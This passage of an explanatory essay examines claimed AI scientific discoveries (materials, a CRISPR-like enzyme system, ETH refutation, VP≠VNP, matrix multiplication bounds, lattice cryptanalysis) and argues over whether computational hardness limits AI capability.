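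Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, replied that a person could analyse the samples more carefully, but the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can do. This is a reasonable defence of the robotics, but it doesn't support the claim of novelty, which depends on knowing what the robots had made.

Two materials scientists, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, made a related criticism of GNoME in 2024. They found little evidence that its list contained compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many of the listed compounds were small variations on known crystals, or contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. Google DeepMind stood by its paper and pointed to the hundreds of predicted crystals that other researchers had made. Those syntheses show that the predictions can be right, but they don't give a success rate for the whole list, because nobody has tried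 to synthesize a random sample of it.

A similar problem arose in 2025 with a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen that Microsoft researchers had designed using a model called MatterGen. They reported making it with its metals partly disordered. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued that it was a disordered compound that had been known since 1972 and was in MatterGen's training data. The usual calculations treat each position in a crystal as holding one kind of atom, so a search that relies on them can keep proposing ordered versions of old disordered materials as if they were new. A check that accounted for disorder would prevent this, but better chemistry robots wouldn't.

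### The disputed enzyme system

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the model had "only high-level direction from our scientists".

The scientists had asked Claude to search public databases for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. Goel (2026) reports in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that the agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out about 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed those down to 20. In one of the 20, an agent reading the raw DNA noticed a long row of evenly spaced repeats beside the gene for the enzyme. CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind modern gene editing,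 also has a row of repeats. Anthropic named the new system ART.

A 2021 paper on the genome of a virus called MarsHill had already identified the enzyme, but according to Anthropic's study, that paper didn't describe the repeats or the accompanying gene. Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) describes a follow-up test that helps explain how people and programs could miss repeats that are visible in the DNA. Anthropic asked seven of its models to describe the same system. When the DNA was in the prompt, the four best models noticed the repeats in at least 90% of attempts. When they got the DNA as files, along with analysis tools, one model's rate fell to 32%. In 39% of those attempts, it never read a stretch of DNA long enough to contain more than one repeat.

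Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that infected bacteria produce large amounts of RNA from the repeats. Their evidence came from an experiment other researchers had published in 2022. Anthropic's laboratory then put the repeats into *E. coli* and again found short RNAs, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*. Nobody had shown that the enzyme is active, that it uses these RNAs, or that the system can edit genes. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results interesting but preliminary.

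Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described "essentially the same finding", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he says he first came across the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, using the same 2022 data. He had also uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude, and he worried that Anthropic had trained later models on them.

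Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists have no access to those conversations. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) presents Mestre's account as a challenge to the claim that the AI made the discovery independently.

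Both accounts of the biology could be true. The DNA was public, and the follow-up test suggests that a strong model will usually notice the repeats if it reads that stretch. In the same week, a team that included Stanford researchers, using a model trained only on DNA, reported similar repeats beside another family of enzymes. So Claude could plausibly have found ART without Mestre's drafts. But the test doesn't show why an agent picked this enzyme out of thousands, and outsiders can't check what was in the training data. Claude searched the literature for earlier reports, but that search couldn't have found an unpublished thesis.

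If Mestre's dates are right, people found the system before Claude did, so Claude's success is not evidence that it can find what experts can't. It would still be evidence that Claude works quickly, since Anthropic says this kind of survey can take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

### Laboratory results and proofs as evidence

An experiment can show that an AI system is right about the physical world, which a proof can't do because it shows only what follows from a set of axioms. For example, when a newly designed protein binds to its target, the program that designed it got something right about real molecules, and no formal checker could have confirmed that in advance.

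Laboratory work also makes failures easier to count. Researchers have to order a fixed set of designs before they know which will bind, so a report can give both the 354 of Claude's designs that succeeded and the 966 that didn't. A company can still choose not to publish an unsuccessful campaign, but when it does publish a campaign, it is hard to leave out the number of designs tested.

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases or show that no solution exists, which no number of experiments can do. The 90 failures on maltose-binding protein don't prove that it has no small binders, because they are compatible with an average hit rate of up to about 3%, and different design methods might do better. A checked proof also remains settled, whereas the A-Lab's count of 41 successes fell when other chemists examined the same X-ray data.

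In both fields, a solution can pass its check and still not be what people wanted. A Lean proof may establish the wrong theorem, and a protein may bind tightly but be useless as a medicine. To find out whether a protein works as a medicine, researchers have to test it in cells, then in animals and finally in people, and those tests cost far more than $200 each.

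## What hardness results imply for the limits of AI

Complexity theory seems to supply a general argument that AI can't go far beyond what people can do:

1. Many useful tasks, such as scheduling, designing molecules and finding proofs, contain NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as every problem in NP.
2. Every method for an NP-hard problem takes exponential time.
3. Computing budgets can't keep pace with exponential growth.
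4. So even a very capable AI system can't do much better at these tasks than people do.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, disputes arguments that hardness results limit AI in his essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*. He objects that they rely on many questionable premises and ignore constant factors, additional resources and the large returns that a small advantage in intelligence can bring. He is right about most tasks, with cryptography the main exception.

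### Typical inputs and good-enough answers

A problem can be NP-hard even if most of the inputs that come up in practice are easy. Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, makes this point about SAT in an interview quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*. Engineers solve SAT problems all the time, although nobody knows how to solve the worst ones much faster than by trying all 2^n assignments. Protein folding is similar, since natural proteins are much easier than the worst case.

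In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow uses "Optiland" for the situation we seem to be in, where AI and other advances bring most of the benefits of P = NP while our encryption remains secure. This is odd, because a proof of P = NP that gave a practical algorithm would bring those benefits but also break the encryption.

If P = NP, we could quickly find the smallest circuit that fits a set of labelled examples, since checking whether a given circuit fits them is fast. A small circuit that fits many examples usually predicts new ones well, so this would be a nearly ideal way to learn. Training a neural network also produces something that fits the examples, but it isn't guaranteed to work and doesn't find the smallest solution. It works well enough on photographs, speech and proteins, which are full of patterns, but fails on well-encrypted messages because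 cryptographers designed them to look random.

Many tasks don't need the best possible answer. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long. By June, researchers had proved that no route is shorter than 855,528 units, so his was at most 0.008% too long. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* reports that proving his route was the shortest took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of work by one computer, but a traveler could have used the route fourteen months earlier.

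But approximation has limits too. If we toss a coin for each variable in a 3-SAT formula, we satisfy seven-eighths of the clauses on average, because only one of the eight possible assignments to a clause's three variables makes it false. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that guaranteeing any larger fraction, such as 88%, is NP-hard, even for formulas whose clauses can all be satisfied at once. So for some problems, guaranteeing an answer slightly better than a random one is as hard as guaranteeing an exact one, at least in the worst case.

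### Budgets, methods and people

Exhaustive search takes about 2^n steps to solve a 3-SAT problem with n variables, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more variables in the same time. But people also find better methods, and the best one known for 3-SAT before October 2026 takes about 1.307^n steps. With a budget of 2^60 steps, exhaustive search can handle 60 variables in the worst case, and the better method can handle about 155. A budget a thousand times larger would let the better method handle about 26 more. Both methods take exponential time, and complexity classes don't distinguish between them.

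Complexity classes also ignore constant factors, which can be enormous. Linear programming is the task of maximising a quantity such as profit with limited materials and time, when profit and resource use both rise in proportion to output. A 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology describes a linear programming problem in production planning that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors account for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for roughly 43,000. Linear programming had been known to be in P since 1979, so its complexity class did not change over that period.

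The inference from "there is a limit" to "people are close to it" has the least support. Theorems about running time apply to brains as well as computers, and none of them implies that human ability is near the limit. Perfect play on an n × n chessboard provably takes exponential time if games may last long enough, yet chess programs beat every human player. They can win with moves that are far from perfect, as long as those moves are better than their opponent's.

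Branwen's point about small advantages applies here. A player who wins 55% of single games wins a 101-game match about 84% of the time and a 1,001-game match more than 99% of the time. An AI system that is slightly better at a hard problem could therefore win almost every contest with many rounds, even if neither side plays close to optimally.

### What remains of the argument

Someone who thinks hardness results limit AI can concede that AI systems may surpass people and still argue that progress after that will be slow. This could happen if each small improvement on a hard task multiplies the computing required. Some evidence fits this view, such as AlphaProof using 360,000 times as much computing per problem to roughly double the number of competition problems it solved. But that pattern describes a single method, and a better method can get the same results with much less computing. The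 argument from diminishing returns is therefore only as strong as the case that no better method exists.

The case that computational hardness limits AI is strongest when someone chooses inputs to be hard, such as products of two large random primes. If factoring these products is hard on average, which nobody has proved, even an AI system far more capable than any person would generally be unable to factor them.

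### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Another argument for a cap comes from how language models work. Nearly all of them are transformers, which choose each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers, perhaps 60. Each layer works on every position in the text at once, so a longer text gets more parallel work but no more sequential steps.

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and the task is to find where it ends up after a list of swaps. Following the ball takes one step per swap. Working in parallel is quicker, because swaps 1 and 2 can be combined into a single rearrangement, swaps 3 and 4 into another, and so on, and the results can then be combined in pairs until one rearrangement is left. This takes ten rounds for 1,024 swaps, and one more round each time the list doubles. A network with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited number of rounds, so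 it can't finish a long enough list this way.

In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a type of circuit called TC⁰ can do anything a transformer does in one pass, if the transformer stores its numbers with limited precision. TC⁰ circuits have a fixed depth and polynomially many gates, including some that take a majority vote. Most complexity theorists think such circuits can't follow the ball through lists of every length, but nobody has proved this. A commenter on Fortnow's post finds it "maddening" that almost 40 years of work have not produced strong bounds even for circuits this weak.

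The limit is also mild at realistic sizes. If each round took two layers, a network with 60 layers could fit 30 rounds, enough in principle for a billion swaps. Training might never produce a network that works this way, but that failure of training would not follow from the theorem.

A model can get around the limit by writing out intermediate results. If it outputs the ball's position after every swap, each pass has to handle only one swap, and the next pass can read the result from the text. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that transformers allowed to write polynomially many tokens before answering can solve exactly the problems in P. This loosely fits the experiments. GPT-5.2, for example, solved hardly any of Waugh's logic puzzles with reasoning switched off.

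Tools make it easier to get past the limits of a single pass. A model that wrote down the ball's position after each of a million swaps would probably make a mistake, but a ten-line program would not. Once a model can write at length or run programs, the theorems about a single pass no longer restrict it. The remaining limits apply to computers in general, and most of them rest on assumptions.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

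In October 2026 two AI companies announced that the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), one of the most widely used hardness assumptions, is false. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed ETH in 1999. It is the claim that, for some number δ > 0, every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(δn) steps on some formulas with n variables. The number δ may be tiny, but it must not shrink as n grows.

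The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is the claim that, for some constant δ > 0, no method can solve every 3-SAT problem with n variables within 2^(δn) steps. It is stronger than P ≠ NP, which is compatible with a method that takes 2^√n steps. Such a method would refute ETH, because √n eventually falls below δn for every fixed δ > 0. Researchers call a method with this property subexponential.

Researchers use ETH as an assumption to show that other problems can't be solved faster than a certain speed. Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers relied on it, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, told WIRED that about 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need another look, NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports.

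OpenAI announced on 26 October that its internal model had found a subexponential method for counting all the solutions of a formula with clauses of a fixed length, which is more than a refutation requires. Anthropic published a separate refutation a few hours later. Both companies date the discovery to 16 October, and Anthropic says its model found the core algorithm without human input, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026). If the discoveries were independent, which outsiders can't confirm, at least two systems were able to find the answer.

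Both proofs come with Lean code. OpenAI's Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than the paper, though one that still refutes ETH, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien expected the proof to survive scrutiny, but pointed out that people still have to check whether the Lean statement matches the claim.

Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams are organising an outside review. They wrote that their involvement should not count as certification and asked OpenAI for all the raw data. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI agreed to publish the data and to pay for a conference. A day before the announcement, a panel of mathematical advisers recommended against choosing reviewers in advance, because doing so would give some researchers access before others.

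The reviewers had reached no verdict when the review was reported in late October, and Eurasia Review still described both refutations as claims in early December. Two papers from November 2026 describe them differently. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues) treats the hypothesis as false, while *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* says only that the two preprints "claim to refute" it. A shared mistake is unlikely because the two proofs came from competing companies and were both checked in Lean, but the human review isn't finished.

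Impagliazzo said he would have preferred a person to find the proof and explain how they had thought of it, according to The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*. Williams was less troubled. He has long doubted a stronger version of the hypothesis, and says that assuming it is false gives him good ideas even when he fails to disprove it.

### Faster in theory only

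*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) gives the running time of Anthropic's method as:

2^(O(n × log log n / √log n))

The O hides a constant factor. If we take that constant to be 1 and use logarithms to base 2, we can compare the exponent with that of the best earlier method, whose 1.307^n steps equal 2^(0.386n):

| Variables | Exponent of the new method | Exponent of the earlier method |
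|---|---|---|
| 2^20 (about a million) | 0.97n | 0.386n |
| 2^100 | 0.66n | 0.386n |
| 2^560 | 0.386n | 0.386n |
| 2^1000 | 0.32n | 0.386n |

On this generous assumption, the new method catches up at about 2^560 variables, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. A more careful analysis in the same paper puts the threshold for methods of this type at about 2^6000 variables. According to Anthropic's own paper, the result has no bearing on solving formulas in practice.

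Most of the old theory also survives with small changes. Brunner and colleagues propose relying on a weaker hypothesis, that no method solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The new methods don't contradict this, since they divide the exponent n by something like √log n, which grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n. For example, suppose a formula of size s can be turned into a scheduling problem of size N = s². ETH ruled out methods for the scheduling problem with an exponent that grows more slowly than √N, and the weaker hypothesis still rules out an exponent of N^0.49.

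The speed-up also does not carry over to every related problem. *Monotone Local Search* explains that it would extend to finding a large set of points in a network with no two joined, but apparently not to several problems where the chosen points must form one connected piece. Expressing that connection as a logical formula takes about n log n variables, and the extra factor of log n adds more time than the new method saves.

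An assumption that researchers had built on for 27 years may well be false, and even if it is, scheduling software will not run any faster. Both points count against using hardness assumptions to predict what AI can do. The assumptions are less secure than their wide use suggests, and even a true one may apply only to inputs far larger than anyone will ever have.

### Limits that AI systems say they have proved

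In November AI systems also produced proofs that certain calculations can't be fast. If the proofs are correct, these results don't depend on any unproved assumption.

One hardness result concerns the permanent of a table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables have many more terms, over six billion for 13 rows and 13 columns, but the permanent still adds them all, while the determinant subtracts some. If the table uses ones and zeros to show which workers can do which jobs, the permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job.

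The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes about n³ steps. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, meaning that no circuit of additions and multiplications computes it in a number of steps that grows only polynomially. The conjecture, written VP ≠ VNP, is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, but proving it would not settle P versus NP.

Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs of the VP ≠ VNP conjecture on 23 November, Anthropic about six hours earlier. Both proofs have Lean versions, and Anthropic's has passed an external check by three independently written programs, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, Anthropic states in its documentation that no human mathematician has checked its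 proof.

Three months earlier, this had looked distant. In August, OpenAI's model had proved a very weak bound for the permanent. Aaronson wrote in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that this result excited him most in that batch. One of his readers replied that it could hardly lead towards VP ≠ VNP, since the same technique gives bounds at least as strong for formulas that are easy to compute. The reader may have been right about the technique, but this objection was a poor guide to how soon a proof would come.

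The theorem would rule out a fast exact formula for the permanent, for people and AI alike. But Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda showed in 2001 that if no entry in the matrix is negative, a randomised method can quickly estimate the permanent to within any chosen percentage. A planner could therefore still quickly estimate how many ways there are to assign the jobs.

OpenAI's claim is about matrix multiplication, which AI systems perform constantly. The textbook method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to 2.81, and by 2024 others had lowered it to about 2.371. In October OpenAI published a method that lowers it to 2.25, or arbitrarily close to that. On 24 November it released a proof that no method can go lower, because the task always needs at least n^2.25 / 2 multiplications or divisions.

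The second proof is less secure than those for the permanent. Its Lean version covers only calculations without division, and nobody had announced an independent review when *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) appeared. OpenAI describes these manuscripts as raw research output that may contain problems, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică*. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, reports that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun puts the best exponent at 2, which contradicts OpenAI's result.

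If OpenAI is right, the lower bound on the number of multiplications needed to multiply two matrices is still far below the number computers use now. For two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices, the textbook method takes 10¹² multiplications, while the lower bound is 500 million, or 2,000 times fewer. Practical programs will probably never get close to that bound, because methods with low exponents tend to have large constant factors.

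The same manuscript seems to contain a theorem that OpenAI hadn't announced. Williams and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed that one step of the proof implies that circuits need at least about n(log n)^a gates, for some positive number a, to check whether a list of n items contains a duplicate. Nobody had previously proved that general circuits for such a problem need more than some fixed multiple of n gates, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. Specialists haven't verified that step of the proof, and a preprint of 4 December that states the bound separately hasn't been peer reviewed.

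Proving P ≠ NP by counting gates would require a lower bound larger than every fixed power of n, and n(log n)^a is barely larger than n. That gap is part of why Fortnow wrote in June that he didn't expect a proof either way in his lifetime, from people or machines. Another difficulty is that a fast method doesn't have to search at all. For all we can prove, he explains, some bizarre numerical test on a network might reveal whether it contains a large group of points that are all joined, and a proof of P ≠ NP has to rule out every such method. Aaronson has become more hopeful, writing after the November results that for the first time a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off, according to Root.cz. Such a proof would be a great event in mathematics, but it would matter little for forecasts about AI because it wouldn't show whether typical inputs are hard.

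### Cryptography

Cryptographers deliberately create search problems. A solution, the secret key, always exists, but they draw it at random from a range chosen to make typical cases hard. An attacker can't switch to an easier case or accept an approximate answer. This makes cryptography the best test of Fortnow's claim that AI gives us the benefits of P = NP while encryption stays secure.

AI systems have already found cryptographic weaknesses that experts had missed. In July Anthropic reported that its model Mythos Preview had improved the best known attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, the improvement took 60 hours and effectively halved the scheme's key strength. The model also found a better attack on a deliberately weakened version of the widely used cipher AES.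 Neither result affected a system in use.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which relies on problems about grids of points in many dimensions. In 2024 the US standards institute NIST based two standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, on such problems to protect data against future quantum computers. One of the papers describes a quantum algorithm that solves some of the underlying problems faster than earlier methods, but only at key sizes far larger than those in use. At the sizes in use, it is much slower than known attacks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

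The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 outside researchers, came to a similar conclusion. It called the necessary number of operations "galactic", and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) puts it at a 302-digit number at least, which is the size of 2^1000. Researchers who had reviewed the paper told NPR that the quantum computer would need more atoms than the observable universe contains (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

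As in the ETH result, the method has an advantage only at sizes nobody will reach, but here cryptographers have to plan for improvements. The review group expects some soon and considers it an open question whether they could ever lead to a practical attack on the real standards. Anthropic says its long-term confidence in "structured" lattices, which both standards use, has fallen somewhat, while the other three papers raised its confidence in slower "unstructured" ones. The review group and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre still advise organisations to adopt the new standards and to build systems that let them quickly replace one algorithm with another, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

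Much more alarming stories had circulated in the week before. On 24 November Aaronson wrote on his blog that he had heard "many, many rumours" that one or both companies had a fast method for factoring large numbers, which would break the RSA encryption used across the internet. He added that these were only rumours, and that what he considered nearly certain was much less dramatic. The next day he wrote that he was "virtually certain", from several sources he trusts, that the companies were holding back one or more important results in cryptography, but he didn't know what they were. On 27 November he said he had specific information about a coming theoretical advance that would not endanger systems in use. All of this is second-hand, as Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) makes clear.

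Charles Guillemet of the company Ledger had heard of three breakthroughs, in factoring, in the elliptic-curve cryptography that protects Bitcoin, and in a lattice problem called Ring-LWE, according to CryptoPotato's *Scott Aaronson Is ‘Virtually Certain’ OpenAI or Anthropic Has Cryptography ‘Bombshells’*. The lattice rumour fits what Anthropic published three days later, and may have been a distorted version of the November papers. There is no public evidence for the other two, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has confirmed them. Google published a new factoring algorithm that week, but Aaronson described it as a theoretical result that is no use for breaking codes.

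The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted after the July results, thinks this is a good time for AI to become skilled at attacking codes, because standards bodies are still choosing among new schemes and those that survive the attacks will deserve more trust. He thinks this holds unless AI undermines every hard problem cryptographers have, or we live in Impagliazzo's Minicrypt, a hypothetical world where public-key encryption is impossible.

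Nobody can prove that a cryptographic scheme is secure without assuming that some problem is hard, so trust in these schemes has always come from failed attacks. A failed attack by a powerful AI system could give others strong evidence that a scheme is secure, but only if companies publish which schemes their models failed to break and how much computing they used on each.
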